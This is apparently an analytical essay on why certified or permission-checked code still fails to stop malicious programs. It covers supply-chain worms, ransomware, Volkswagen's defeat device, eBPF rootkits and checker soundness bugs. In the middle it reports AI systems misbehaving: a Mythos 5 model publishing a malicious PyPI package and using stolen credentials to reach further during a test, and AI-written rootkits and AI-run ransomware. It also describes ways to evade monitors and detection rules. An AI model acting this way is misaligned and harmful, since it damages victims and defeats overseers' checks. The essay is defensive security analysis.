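The new condition on read_file stops the theft of the key, whether the certificate covers the condition or a sandbox enforces it. Either way, the host must work out which file a path leads to, because a check that only compares the text of the path would miss a link inside the notes folder that points to the key. The key could also leak if another program copied it into the folder.

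The sync program's author can still steal Ana's notes by writing their own login token into the code. The backup server has many customers and uses the token sent with the data to select an account, so the notes are uploaded to the author's account. The program reads only the notes and contacts only the backup server, so it stays within both permissions. If it also uploads a copy to Ana's account, she will find her backup in place and have no reason to look further.

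The host could close this gap by withholding Ana's token from the program and offering a more specialised function that always stores data in her account, so that the program never chooses the recipient. But somebody has to write such a function for each service, and it doesn't suit a program that must choose recipients, such as an email client. The host also can't control what happens to data after it arrives. Ernst and colleagues say a consumer must either trust a recipient outside the device or verify it by other means.

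Access control can prevent a theft if the program doesn't need the secret, or doesn't need to contact any place where the thief could collect it. If the program's legitimate work requires both, the permissions for that work also allow the theft. Preventing the theft then requires a policy on what the program does with the data after reading it, such as noninterference, which forbids secret inputs from affecting anything an outsider can observe.

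### Thefts through package registries

Most recent thefts of this kind have come through package registries, where developers download code that other people wrote. An installed package usually runs with all the permissions of the developer who installed it. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) sorts malicious packages from npm, the main JavaScript registry, by behaviour. Of the 4,350 packages that sent data out, 4,144 also collected data on the victim's machine, the most common pair of behaviours.

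The best-known case is Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread through npm in September 2025. *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, reports that it compromised over 500 packages. The worm didn't need direct access to memory to steal data or to spread. It searched each machine for credentials, particularly GitHub tokens and keys for the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. It sent what it found to an address the attacker controlled and also uploaded it to a public GitHub repository. It then used the developer's npm credentials to publish infected versions of other packages.

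A second wave followed in November 2025. GitGuardian, a company that searches for leaked secrets, reports that the attacker's address in the first wave soon hit a rate limit. The new version uploaded the secrets straight to public GitHub repositories that it created with stolen credentials. By 26 November it had infected 754 packages. GitGuardian examined 20,649 of the repositories and found 33,185 different secrets, of which 3,760 still worked. More probably worked when they were stolen, before their owners cancelled them. Unit 42 (2025), the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, counted over 25,000 malicious repositories across about 350 GitHub users.

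If the worm found no GitHub token on a machine, it searched GitHub for a repository it had created with an earlier victim's credentials, took the token stored there, and uploaded the new secrets under that victim's account. This resembles the sync program sending Ana's notes to the wrong account on a permitted server. Limiting uploads to each victim's own account would not have protected the secrets either, because the repositories were public.

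The cases in Rust were smaller. Besides faster_log and async_println, the crates.io team removed two more pairs of packages in December 2025. *Malicious crates evm-units and uniswap-utils* (2025) reports 7,257 downloads for evm-units and 7,441 for uniswap-utils, which depended on it, so the two figures probably overlap. The other pair, finch-rust and sha-rust, had 28 and 153 downloads. According to RustSec, a database of security advisories for Rust, evm-units was apparently meant to steal cryptocurrency (*evm-units was removed from crates.io for malicious code*, 2026) and sha-rust to steal credentials from local files (*sha-rust was removed from crates.io for malicious code*, 2026). In February 2026 the crates.io team announced that it would stop writing a blog post about every malicious package because the posts had become noise (*An update to the malicious crate notification policy*).

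The attacks of 2026 were larger. On 14 July, Microsoft (2026) identified a compromise of the npm packages of AsyncAPI, a widely used specification with code-generation tools. ChainDrop, a descendant of Shai-Hulud, followed three weeks later. Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, traces it to the GitHub account of a maintainer of keyv, a storage library with around 127 million downloads a week. The two billion in the title refers to the packages' usual monthly installs, not the number of machines that ran the worm.

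Even the number of poisoned packages is uncertain. *Keyv-Linked npm Worm Poisons Hundreds of Packages* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the security company SafeDep verified poisoned versions of 79 packages, while another, Aikido, put the total at 868 or more. At the time, outsiders could not reproduce the larger figure from a complete public list.

ChainDrop stole npm and GitHub tokens, cloud credentials and SSH keys, the kind of private key that the harmful sync program uploads. According to Microsoft, it encrypted them so that only the attacker could read them, then sent them over an ordinary secure web connection, with a public GitHub repository as the fallback. A filter that searched outgoing traffic for tokens would have found only encrypted data. Some of the poisoned packages also carried valid provenance, a signed record that a package came from its usual build process. The record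 was accurate because the attackers had used that process.

In November 2026 someone used 4,837 stolen GitHub accounts to plant a credential-stealing script in 8,093 public repositories. The script ran in at least 1,806 of them, according to *Хакеры захватили 4837 аккаунтов GitHub и внедрили похититель секретов в тысячи репозиториев* (2026), a Russian news report. It copied cloud credentials, SSH settings, keys for AI services and the repository's contents, and sent them to remote servers or through Telegram. In a sample of 200 of the malicious changes, about a fifth sent the data only through Telegram.

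Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's AI model Mythos 5 also published a malicious package of this kind during a security test. The package stayed on PyPI, the public Python registry, for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of them belonged to a security company. The package took that company's credentials, and Mythos 5 then used them to reach more of its infrastructure.

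### Would finer permissions have stopped them?

Few of these packages needed the access they used to steal data. For example, a caching library can work without reading SSH keys, and a logging library without contacting a stranger's server. A system that gave each package only the access it needed could have stopped many of the thefts without analysing code or tracking how data moves through it.

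*Certified Purity for Cognitive Workflow Executors* (2026) cites Deno, which runs JavaScript programs without access to the network, files or environment settings unless the user grants it. WASI, a system interface for WebAssembly, similarly lets a program open only the folders the host has given it. In both, permissions normally cover a whole program, so a logging package inside a web application shares the application's network access. *NodeShield* (2025) and an earlier tool, LavaMoat, set permissions for each package.

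Separate permissions for each package would have stopped faster_log from sending the keys it found directly over the network. Like the genuine package, it had a plausible reason to read files, but it had no reason to use the network. It could still have written the keys to a log that another part of the application uploaded. Network restrictions would also have hindered the poisoned version of arrayref, the Rust package that ran a malicious build script in August 2026. StepSecurity built a project that used it and recorded connections to the five expected hosts, then one to a host that no Rust build needs. A consumer who allowed only the five expected hosts would have blocked that last connection.

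But one of the five was github.com, where Shai-Hulud put its stolen secrets. A list of permitted hosts would therefore have stopped arrayref's script but let Shai-Hulud's uploads through. Restricting what the package could read would have worked better against Shai-Hulud, because most packages don't need a developer's tokens.

Restrictions also have to be in force before a package is installed, because permissions that take effect only when the application starts cannot stop code that runs during installation. ChainDrop ran its code from a script that npm starts before it finishes installing a package, and Microsoft reports that the second Shai-Hulud wave did the same. Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) describes an October 2026 attack on Tensorlake, a company whose product isolates AI agents and the code they write. Someone published a malicious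 version of the package developers install to use the service. The sandbox had no flaw, but the package ran outside it, on developers' own machines, during installation.

A ban on installation scripts would have stopped that attack but not the one on AsyncAPI's packages, whose malicious code ran when a program imported them. The consumer has to restrict packages both during installation and afterwards.

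In 7,309 cases in the November 2026 campaign, the attacker changed an existing workflow, the file that tells GitHub which commands to run when it builds or tests a project. This file can also set the job's permissions, so someone who can edit it can often grant the script more access. Permissions protect the consumer only if neither the producer nor someone using the producer's account can rewrite them.

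Finally, some packages need the access that a thief would want. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026) reconstructs 12 attacks in which someone used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of existing packages. The latest, in 2026, involved axios, a library for making web requests that would be useless if a permission system denied it network access. A tool that publishes packages needs even more access, because it must read the developer's npm token and send files to npm. An infected version could hide the token in the next package it published, and the thief could then download that package from npm like any other user.

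## Doing damage with permitted actions

A program that sends no data to strangers can still harm its user by destroying files or returning wrong results, and it can work correctly until a certain date before doing either.

Suppose Ana lets the sync program change and delete files in her notes folder so that it can clear out notes it has already uploaded. That permission also lets it delete notes it never uploaded. It could also change a few digits in each file before uploading it, which Ana would discover only when she needed the backup. Adding one to a number doesn't change its type, so the type checker accepts a program that does this. The program's author can delay either action until a chosen date, because comparing two dates is also well-typed.

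A delay of this kind can hide a deletion from a test, since Ana won't see a deletion set for June if she runs the program in May. But a proof has to cover every date, so if the policy forbids the deletion, the program has no valid proof, no matter how rare the trigger is. If the policy allows the deletion, the author doesn't need a delay to get past the checker.

### An encrypting backup and ransomware

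Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that its operator can demand payment for the key. Some backup programs do nearly the same thing, with the important difference that the user holds the key. They read each file, encrypt it, write the encrypted copy to an archive and delete the original to save space.

Public-key encryption makes the comparison exact. It uses a pair of keys, a public key pk that encrypts and a private key sk that decrypts:

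Dec(sk, Enc(pk, m)) = m for every message m

Two copies of a backup program can differ only in the public key written into them. Ana can open her archive if the key is hers, but not if it is a criminal's. If Ana and the criminal made their keys with the same standard tool, both keys come from the same probability distribution, and nothing in either shows whose it is. A checker that sees only the program is therefore equally likely to accept either copy.

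More computing time would not help the checker, nor would a full record of what each copy did on the machine, because both copies read the same files and call the same functions in the same order. The harm depends on who has the private key, which may be on a computer in another country.

Tools that watch programs as they run have the same difficulty. The developers of one such tool, CryptoDrop, acknowledge that it "cannot distinguish whether the user or ransomware is encrypting a set of documents" (quoted in Loeb, 2016).

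### Policies that can tell them apart

This argument applies to every policy that does not distinguish Ana's key from a stranger's. Memory safety, type safety, control-flow integrity, resource bounds and ordinary permission lists do not, so each must accept both copies or reject both.

The argument does not apply to a policy that includes the missing fact. Ana can give the host her public key and require programs to encrypt only with that key. An honest producer can comply by taking the key from the host. The criminal's copy then has no valid proof.

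But this rule alone is too weak. A program could encrypt an empty file with Ana's key and then delete her notes, or it could overwrite the notes with random bytes and encrypt nothing. A better rule applies to the deletion itself:

a program may delete f only if the archive holds some c with Dec(sk, c) = contents(f)

Here sk is Ana's private key. Neither the program nor the checker needs it, because the equation for decryption holds for any matching pair of keys. The producer only has to prove that the program encrypted all of f with pk and stored the result before deleting f. The policy must also treat overwriting a file as deleting its old contents, and it must protect the archived copies from later deletion.

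A simpler policy doesn't let the program delete or overwrite anything, and leaves the host to remove old originals after, say, a month. This policy rejects both copies as written, but an honest producer can easily leave out the deletion step.

The consumer still has to be right about facts outside the proof. If Ana has lost her private key, a program with a valid proof will archive her notes in a form nobody can read.

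### The Volkswagen defeat device

The software in Volkswagen's diesel cars did harm only under certain conditions, and it needed no memory error to do so. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of using a defeat device, which weakens a car's emission controls in normal driving. The cars passed the official tests, but some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road.

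Regulators run these tests on a dynamometer, which holds the car in place while its wheels turn, and the car follows a published schedule of speeds. The US city test, for example, lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 17.77 kilometres. A manufacturer can write software to recognise the schedule.

In *How They Did It* (2017), Contag, Li and colleagues reconstructed the device from the software in the engine control unit. Bosch made the unit and wrote its code, and carmakers adapted the code to each model by setting constants. A signal called the "acoustic condition" recorded whether the car might be undergoing a test. The software turned the signal on when the engine started if air pressure and the coolant, fuel and oil temperatures were within limits that ordinary drives easily met. It turned the signal off once it could rule out a test.

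Early versions did this after a set time or number of engine revolutions. From May 2007 the software also compared the distance driven with pairs of curves, each of which marked out a band around one or more official tests. If d(s) is the distance covered after s seconds, a test remained possible at time t as long as, for at least one pair i,

lowerᵢ(s) ≤ d(s) ≤ upperᵢ(s) for every s ≤ t

A car that left a band could not re-enter it, and once it had left all of them the software switched to normal driving.

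The number of pairs grew from five to seven and then ten. One of the later bands was loose enough to fit ten test cycles. By December 2014, the software for some Passats therefore checked the steering wheel as well. For three of the bands, turning the wheel more than 20 degrees for over a second ruled out a test, since a car on a dynamometer doesn't need to be steered. California's regulator was investigating Volkswagen's emissions by then.

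The signal selected between two groups of engine settings, including those for fuel injection and exhaust recirculation. Recirculating exhaust reduces nitrogen oxides but produces more soot, which wears out the particulate filter. Contag and colleagues cite a legal complaint in which New York's attorney general alleged that the filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles at normal load, instead of the required 120,000. Weaker emission controls on the road reduced the wear.

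The researchers worked from Bosch documents and engine software that car enthusiasts traded online, and from software on Volkswagen's portal for repair shops. After working out the logic by hand, they wrote a tool, CurveDiff, that searches for it without running the code. CurveDiff looks for two curve lookups that take the same time value, use different curves and feed the same range check. It then extracts the curves and compares them with the published test cycles.

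CurveDiff successfully analysed 924 of 963 firmware images, which are copies of the engine software, and found a defeat device in 406 of those 924, or 44 per cent. At least one band was active in 333 of the 406 images, and the constants disabled every band in the other 73. The same code could therefore detect tests or do nothing, depending on constants that a carmaker set later, so a certificate would have to cover the constants as well as the code.

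All of this was ordinary work for engine software, which has to read sensors, compare numbers and control valves. The engines would have polluted just as much if their software had been certified as memory-safe. A proof could have prevented the fraud if the policy had included the legal limit on nitrogen oxides, because a proof covers every possible drive and not only those on a public schedule. But the producer would have needed a reliable mathematical model of how the engine's settings affect its exhaust.

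A narrower policy could forbid the settings to depend on how closely the car has followed a test cycle, but a manufacturer could then use another clue, such as whether the air conditioning is on. Emissions tests ran with it off. From 1991 to 1995, General Motors' Cadillacs burned a richer fuel mixture when it was on, which pushed carbon monoxide emissions over the limit. Contag and colleagues also found a timer in the Fiat 500X, which has a catalyst that traps nitrogen oxides. Once the engine had run for 1,600 seconds, about as long as a standard test, the software purged the catalyst less often.

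Regulators can't ban every such dependence. US rules allow software to reduce emission controls when the engine is starting, or when the vehicle needs protection against damage or an accident. Whether a reduction counts as a defeat device therefore depends on what the engine needs as well as on the code, and courts have often had to decide. *10 years of Dieselgate*, by Domke and Burger, describes how Domke has examined dozens of engine programs since 2015. More often than not, a court eventually found that the suspicious logic he identified was a defeat device.

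### Ransomware that AI systems write or run

The security company ESET (2025) announced the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. The program is written in Go and runs Lua scripts that it generates with a language model. ESET had not seen it in any real attack. NYU Tandon explains in *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* that it was a research prototype from the university. *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes the prototype and tests of it in a controlled setting.

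Both languages normally protect programs from memory errors, and the prototype had only an ordinary user's privileges. Once someone had put it on the machine, it could damage the user's files without exploiting a flaw.

Unlike the sync program, PromptLock runs Lua scripts that don't exist when a consumer checks its Go program, and that differ from one run to the next. A certificate of memory safety for the Go program would therefore not cover what the scripts do to files. The consumer would have to check each script before it ran, or demand a proof that the Go program confines any script it receives.

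Criminals have used AI in real attacks too. Infosecurity Magazine reports that in 2025 someone used Claude to develop and distribute several ransomware variants. IBM's *A Slopoly start to AI-enhanced ransomware attacks* describes a ransomware attack in early 2026 in which a criminal group used a script, probably written by a language model, to keep its access to a server for more than a week. The script was a backdoor in PowerShell, another memory-safe language, and did not do the encrypting.

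*JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes what Clark's company, Sysdig, considers the first documented ransomware operation that an AI agent ran from start to finish. A person still set up the infrastructure, found the initial credentials and chose the victim (ITPro, *It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading*). The agent encrypted 1,342 configuration records with the database's own encryption function and deleted the originals. It never stored the key, so nobody can recover the records, even if the victim pays. A policy that required Ana's key, or that allowed deletion only after a recoverable copy existed, would forbid both this attack and ordinary ransomware.

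The same operator returned in July 2026 with a compiled Go program. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) reports that the program contained the attacker's public key and had no network functions, so it could destroy files but not send them anywhere. It closely resembles the criminal's copy of the backup program. Clark attributes the program to the operator but does not claim that an AI system wrote it.

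The victims' machines did not require certificates, so these attacks do not test how well certificates work. A host that ran only certified code would have rejected the Go program because it had no certificate. But if the host's policy required only memory safety, the attacker could have supplied a valid certificate.

### Backups, permissions and review

People already have other defences against sabotage, so certificates may not need to cover it. Backups reverse most deletion and encryption if the harmful program can't reach them, but attackers may try to reach them. Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* describes a 2026 ransomware attack, apparently carried out by a person and an AI agent together, in which the commands included a call to widely used backup software.

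Restoring a backup also loses any work done since the last copy. Clark notes that a company training an AI model can lose weeks or months of work this way, and he puts the cost of rebuilding a typical commercial model at $75,000 to $500,000. Wrong results can do more lasting damage, because backups preserve them. If Ana's service keeps each daily copy for 30 days and a program alters a figure in a note she rarely opens, after a month every copy will contain the wrong figure. Backups also can't undo harm outside the computer, such as pollution from a diesel car's exhaust.

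Permissions limit sabotage the same way they limit theft, by keeping a program away from things its job doesn't involve. But a note editor must be able to change notes, and engine software must be able to control fuel injection. The host can keep old versions of every note, which makes damage easier to undo, but it can't tell from the editor's permissions whether a new version is correct.

Monitoring can limit the damage from a program that has the permissions it needs. *CryptoLock (and Drop It)* (2016) reports that, in experiments, CryptoDrop stopped ransomware after a median loss of 10 files out of nearly 5,100. CryptoDrop looks for programs that tamper with a large amount of data, so it is poorly suited to catching one that alters a single important file.

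Testing finds harm that occurs under the test conditions, and Volkswagen's software avoided causing harm under those conditions. UC San Diego's *Researchers Find Computer Code that Volkswagen Used to Cheat Emissions Tests* quotes Levchenko, one of the researchers who analysed the software, as concluding that "dynamometer testing is just not enough anymore".

Code review can reveal what tests miss, but only if the reviewer recognises it. Bosch's documentation for one version of the engine software included a full diagram of how the software detected tests, on page 3,102 of 8,771, under a name that suggested engine noise. Once Contag and colleagues knew what to look for, their tool CurveDiff could analyse a firmware image in less than two minutes on average. The tool was not designed to find devices like Fiat's timer, which doesn't use curves.

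## Linux kernel programs that pass the verifier and hide intruders

Unlike the machines in those ransomware attacks, the Linux kernel checks one kind of program before running it. A system called eBPF lets people load small programs that run inside the kernel, but only after a checker called the verifier has accepted them. Administrators use eBPF to route network traffic, measure performance and watch for attacks. It is probably the most widely used system for running checked code inside an operating system's kernel. It grew out of a packet filter, the same kind of program that Necula and Lee used to introduce proof-carrying code.

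An eBPF program comes without a proof, so the verifier has to determine from the instructions whether the program is safe. This moves the hard part of checking safety from the producer to the consumer, and the verifier rejects any program it cannot analyze. *BPF Design Q&A* lists some of the verifier's limits. For example, a program can use at most 512 bytes of stack, and the verifier rejects a program if checking it would mean exploring more than a million instructions.

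### What the verifier tracks

The verifier makes two passes, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier*. The first pass checks the program's control-flow graph and rejects loops and unreachable instructions, although kernels since 2019 have accepted loops that the verifier can follow to the end. The second pass simulates the program from its first instruction along every path and records what each register and stack slot could contain.

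This record includes a type, which shows whether a register is empty, holds an ordinary number, or holds a pointer to a particular kind of thing, such as a network packet or the program's own stack. If a program adds two pointers, the result counts as an ordinary number, so the program can't use it as an address. A table lookup may find nothing, so the program must test the result before using it as a pointer.

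The record also includes a range of possible values. If a program reads one byte from a packet, the verifier records that the value lies between 0 and 255. If the program multiplies the value by 14, the verifier raises the upper limit to 3,570 and records that the lowest bit must be zero. If the program then uses the result as an offset into the packet, it must compare the address with the end of the packet before reading. The verifier allows the read only on the branch where the address is inside the packet.

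Following every path separately would take too long in a program with many branches, so when the verifier returns to an instruction, it compares the current state with those it has already accepted there. If one of them covers the current state, the verifier skips the rest of the path.

Unless the kernel's verifier has a bug, a program that passes this single check is memory safe, type safe and guaranteed to finish within a limited time.

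### Helper functions

An eBPF program gets most of its power from helpers, kernel functions it may call. *Detection primitives for eBPF rootkits* (Susini and Muir, 2026) puts the number of helpers at roughly 192. Each type of program may call only some of them. Tracing programs, which monitor the kernel and other software, can use helpers to read arbitrary memory, but programs that handle network traffic cannot.

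The verifier rejects a program if the arguments it passes to a helper don't match the types the helper expects. Like Appel and Felten's rule for print, this check ensures that the call is safe for the system but doesn't restrict the call's purpose.

Kernel developers argued about one of the riskier helpers because of crashes. In 2017 a developer proposed a helper that replaces the return value of a kernel function, so that testers could see how the rest of the kernel responds when the function fails. Molnar (2017), another kernel developer, rejected the proposal because a major advantage of eBPF's restrictions was that programs would "never crash the kernel". Developers later added the helper with limits. According to eBPF Docs' *bpf_override_return*, it exists only in kernels compiled with a particular option and works only on functions that developers have tagged for this kind of test.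 But an intruder may also want to override some of the functions that are safe to override in a test.

### Three rootkits that use permitted helpers

A rootkit is malware that hides an intruder's presence on a machine. In an analysis for the monitoring company Datadog, Susini and Muir examined how three rootkits use eBPF helpers.

VoidLink hides network connections from ss, a tool administrators use to list a machine's open connections. The tool requests the list from the kernel. VoidLink edits the kernel's reply after it reaches the tool's memory but before ss reads it, so that connections on ports chosen by the intruder disappear. The edited reply is still well formed, and ss reports no error.

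To hide intruders, VoidLink uses a helper that writes to the memory of ordinary programs. In the kernel change *Add lockdown check for probe_write_user helper*, Borkmann recalls that the helper was originally meant to "debug, divert, and manipulate execution of semi-cooperative processes". The developers did not let it write to kernel memory because that would have undermined the kernel's integrity.

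LinkPro hides its own eBPF programs. When a tool goes through the list of loaded programs and reaches one of LinkPro's, LinkPro uses the return-value helper to report that the list has ended. Susini and Muir tested this method with a harmless program and found that every program with a higher number also disappeared from the list. LinkPro's developers probably didn't intend to hide those other programs, and doing so can expose the rootkit, because an administrator can still look up a missing program by its number.

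The third rootkit, from a campaign called Atomic Arch, protects the intruder's processes from inspection. If an analyst tries to attach a debugger to one of them, the rootkit kills the debugger using a helper that sends signals. The analyst sees the debugger crash without explanation.

These techniques work even if the verifier has no errors. Each program stays within its permitted memory, calls a helper allowed for its program type, passes valid arguments and finishes. The code that the verifier examines doesn't specify what to hide, because all three programs look up the ports, program numbers or processes in a table that the rest of the malware fills in. If the table were empty, the programs would still pass the verifier but would hide nothing.

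### Who wrote VoidLink, and whether anyone used it

An AI system appears to have written most of VoidLink. The security company Check Point at first thought it was the work of a coordinated team, according to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026). The company changed its mind because the developer had left a directory open on a server, according to Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026). The directory contained source code, plans and a record of instructions to TRAE SOLO, a commercial AI coding assistant.

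The earliest plan, dated 27 November 2025, set out 20 weeks of work for three teams, and other documents described a 30-week project. But according to a test report dated 4 December, VoidLink already worked and had more than 88,000 lines of code. Check Point concluded that the AI system had invented the teams, and that one person had probably directed it to write the plans and then carry them out. When the researchers gave the same documents to a model, it began to produce code that resembled VoidLink's in structure and content.

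Elastic Security Labs' *Illuminating VoidLink* reaches a similar conclusion from a separate collection of the rootkit's source files. The comments explain steps that any kernel programmer would find obvious, and some record a series of failed approaches. But the collection also includes ten successive versions of the program that hides connections from ss, and modules compiled for particular kernels. Elastic takes these as signs that a person was testing the code on real systems while the model wrote and corrected it.

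The AI system may have done less than the one-week figure suggests. Check Point found signs that the developer had given the AI system a small existing codebase to start from. Cisco's security research group, Talos, knows of victims from September 2025, two months before the earliest plan. Talos thinks those victims were attacked with version 1.0 and that the plans were for version 2.0. If so, the AI system was building a new version of a tool that already worked.

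On 13 January 2026, Check Point Research's *Unveiling VoidLink* (2026) reported no evidence of real infections. In February, Talos reported that VoidLink had been used against multiple victims between September 2025 and January 2026, mainly in technology, with some in financial services. Talos could not rule out that this was part of an authorised security test, because VoidLink records every action and gives its users different levels of access, which suits supervised work.

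Synacktiv's *LinkPro* reports that investigators found the LinkPro malware during a financially motivated break-in at an organisation that hosted its systems on Amazon's cloud.

### Does the need for high privilege answer the problem?

A kernel developer could fairly object that the verifier is meant to stop a trusted person's mistakes from crashing the kernel, not to detect malicious intent. The decision about whom to trust comes earlier, since only root, the account with full control of a Linux machine, may load tracing programs. An intruder with root access can usually do as much damage without eBPF, for instance by loading an ordinary kernel module, which the verifier does not examine. VoidLink uses a kernel module to hide files and processes, and an eBPF program to hide connections from ss.

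That account describes the verifier's purpose well, but it implies that eBPF is a poor model for running code from untrusted producers. Administrators often load eBPF programs that other people wrote, such as parts of monitoring products, and give them root privileges. If a human or AI developer added a routine that kills debuggers to such a product, an honest administrator could load it and the verifier would accept it.

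Intruders also have reasons to prefer eBPF to a kernel module. Check Point notes that VoidLink can use eBPF on newer, locked-down systems without installing a traditional module. According to Elastic, VoidLink's developer first tried to hide connections from ss by interfering with the kernel function that reports them, which made the kernel unstable. A comment in the source code describes the eBPF replacement as "more stable". Switching methods may have improved stability more than the verifier did, but a guarantee against crashing the kernel also helps an intruder go unnoticed.

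### Flagging rare helpers

The kernel can already enforce a somewhat richer policy. Linux has a lockdown mode that restricts even root, and Borkmann's change disables the memory-writing helper when lockdown is set to "integrity". This blocks VoidLink's method of hiding connections from ss, but it also blocks legitimate programs that need the helper.

Susini and Muir propose rules that raise an alert and leave the decision to the administrator. If calls(P) is the set of helpers that program P calls, Datadog's software raises an alert when

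calls(P) ∩ {write to user memory, override a return value, send a signal} ≠ ∅

The defense reads the list of helpers while the verifier is checking the program, before the program can run and interfere. Once running, a rootkit could remove itself from the kernel's lists or disconnect the monitoring software. Renaming a rootkit doesn't help it either, because the rules don't depend on the program's name.

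Rules of this kind could not distinguish the two versions of the sync program, but they can detect the three rootkits because each rootkit needs a helper function that most harmless programs don't.

The more often legitimate programs use these helpers, the more false alerts there will be. Susini and Muir say the helpers have almost no legitimate use in production tracing programs, but the history of the memory-writing helper suggests otherwise. For eight years, the kernel printed a warning whenever someone loaded a program that used it. In the patch *Remove bpf_probe_write_user() warning message*, Elver (2024) proposed dropping the warning because the helper had found "successful applications beyond experiments" for which there was no good alternative. A maintainer applied the patch the same day, according to the automated tracker patchwork-bot (2024). Elastic's advice to search the system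 log for the helper's name therefore won't work on kernels that include the change.

Susini and Muir suggest two ways to reduce false alarms but give no figures on how well either works. An administrator can exclude known tools by name or location, although an intruder with root access could put a rootkit in an excluded location. The administrator can also treat alerts for two or more of the helpers within an hour as much stronger evidence than a single alert. LinkPro would probably meet that condition, because it also changes the directory listings that other programs receive. VoidLink's program for deceiving ss seems to need only the memory-writing helper, so on its own it would produce just one alert.

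An intruder can also avoid all three helpers. LinkPro has a second eBPF module that watches network traffic and opens a back door when a particular packet arrives. Network programs cannot call these helpers, so this module would not trigger an alert. Kernel developers also now add most new functions as kfuncs, which eBPF programs can call but are not on the list of helpers. A rule based on that list could miss a kfunc that does the same thing as a helper.

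Blocking eBPF would not stop LinkPro, but it would make LinkPro easier to find. If its hiding module fails to load, LinkPro installs a shared library that filters the information other programs receive. Synacktiv found that the library hid LinkPro's network port from netstat, an older tool, but not from ss.

A program can steal data without using any of the rare helpers. A tracing program could read Ana's private key from memory while another program is using the key, then leave a copy in a table for an ordinary program to upload. A rule against the memory-reading helpers would flag this program, but it would also flag many legitimate tracing tools.

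## How an error in the checker lets a false certificate through

The checker's conclusion about each harmful program so far was true. A program can also get through on a false certificate if the checker has a soundness bug, an error that makes it accept evidence for something untrue. Suppose Ana's host lets the sync program read only her notes folder, and keeps the list of permitted folders in ordinary memory. A memory-safe program can't access that list, but one falsely certified as memory-safe could add the folder that holds her private key, then call read_file to read the key.

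A checker can accept a false certificate in four ways. It may apply an unsound rule, one that leads to false conclusions even when followed exactly. The rule may be sound, but the code that applies it may be faulty. The rules may describe a machine that differs from the one that runs the program. Or the checker may be designed to accept some things on trust. Honest producers rarely run into these errors, and often don't notice when they do. A hostile producer can study the checker in advance and needs to find only one error.

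### Unsound rules and inconsistent policies

Appel and Felten found a flaw of this kind in the policy of Special J, a compiler that produced proof-carrying code from Java. The policy treated each address as permanently readable or unreadable. In Necula's earlier compiler, Touchstone, readability depended on the contents of memory, so after every write the producer had to prove that the readable addresses were still readable. Dropping this dependence simplified proofs, but Special J also let programs request more memory through a function called malloc. If readability never changes, the words that malloc returns must have been readable before the call, even though the producer couldn't prove it until then.

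That is odd but not contradictory, and Special J's policy was consistent as written. Appel and Felten then imagine a later maintainer who adds two rules:

- A program may not call exit until at least 30 words are readable.
- The host guarantees that a program can obtain at least 100 words from malloc.

The maintainer wants every program to call malloc before it exits. The second rule guarantees that 100 words will be readable after a call to malloc, but under this policy a word that is ever readable is always readable. The 100 words are therefore readable from the start, so a program that exits at once without calling malloc still has a valid proof that it obeyed the first rule.

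An early exit does little damage, but a contradiction in the policy would do far more. Suppose the maintainer also records, correctly, that a new program starts with only 20 readable words. The policy now implies both that at least 100 words are readable and that at most 20 are. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction. If A is true, then "A or S" is true for any statement S, and if A is also false, S must be true. The producer can choose "this program is safe" as S, and so get a certificate for any program.

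Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, found a real rule with this effect in BCF, a proposed proof checker for eBPF programs in the Linux kernel. The rule replaces the comparison y·a < x·a with a formula that needs no multiplication:

(y ≠ x) and (a ≠ 0) and (y < x exactly when a > 0)

For ordinary integers the comparison and the formula are equivalent, because multiplying by a positive number keeps the order of y and x and multiplying by a negative one reverses it. But processors store numbers in a fixed number of bits. Eight bits can hold signed numbers from −128 to 127, and larger results wrap around, starting again from −128. Take y = 64, x = 0 and a = 2. The product y·a should be 128 but wraps to −128, which is less than x·a, which is 0, so the comparison is true. The formula is false, because a is positive but y is not less than x.

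The rule thus equates a true statement with a false one. Cai and colleagues used it to build a 13-step certificate that BCF's checker accepted as proof of any condition the kernel required. The fix adds one condition to the rule, which is that the numbers must have enough bits to hold the product.

Two rules can also be reasonable separately but unsound together. Rust gives every reference a lifetime, the part of the program during which the memory it refers to is valid. If a function takes a reference to another reference, the compiler assumes that the inner one lives at least as long as the outer one, because no caller could otherwise supply it. A second rule lets a program treat a function as if it required longer-lived arguments than it does. In 2015 a Rust developer reported, as issue 25860, that the second rule can remove the reason for the first rule's assumption while the function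 still relies on it. Safe code can then extend a reference's lifetime arbitrarily and use memory after freeing it. The issue was still open in 2025.

### Faulty code for sound rules

Suppose a coding error in the eBPF verifier's range tracking makes it record that a value is always 0, when at run time the value can be 1. The program multiplies the value by 1,000 and uses the result as an offset into a block of 64 bytes. The verifier computes an offset of 0, which lies inside the block, and allows the access. At run time the offset can be 1,000, and the kernel does not repeat the check. The rule that offsets must stay inside the block is sound, but the verifier applied it to the wrong number. Because the producer chooses the multiplier, an error of one in the range can become an error of almost any size in the address.

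The verifier can also make errors when it skips paths that it treats as already covered. *eBPF Misbehavior Detection* (Lyu, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2025) describes a program with two branches that put different values in the same stack slot, which later code uses to compute an address. The verifier failed to track the connection between the slot and the address, so it ignored the slot when it compared the two states. It treated them as equal and never checked the second branch. Someone with permission only to load eBPF programs could have used this bug to write anywhere in the kernel and gain full control of the machine. The developers have fixed it.

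Such errors are hard to find by testing. A fuzzer feeds software large numbers of generated inputs and usually detects errors by crashes, but a verifier doesn't crash when it wrongly accepts a program. Chaignon (2025), in *Fuzzing the Verifier with a Test Oracle*, notes that fuzzers "remain silent" in such cases unless they have an independent way to detect the wrong answer.

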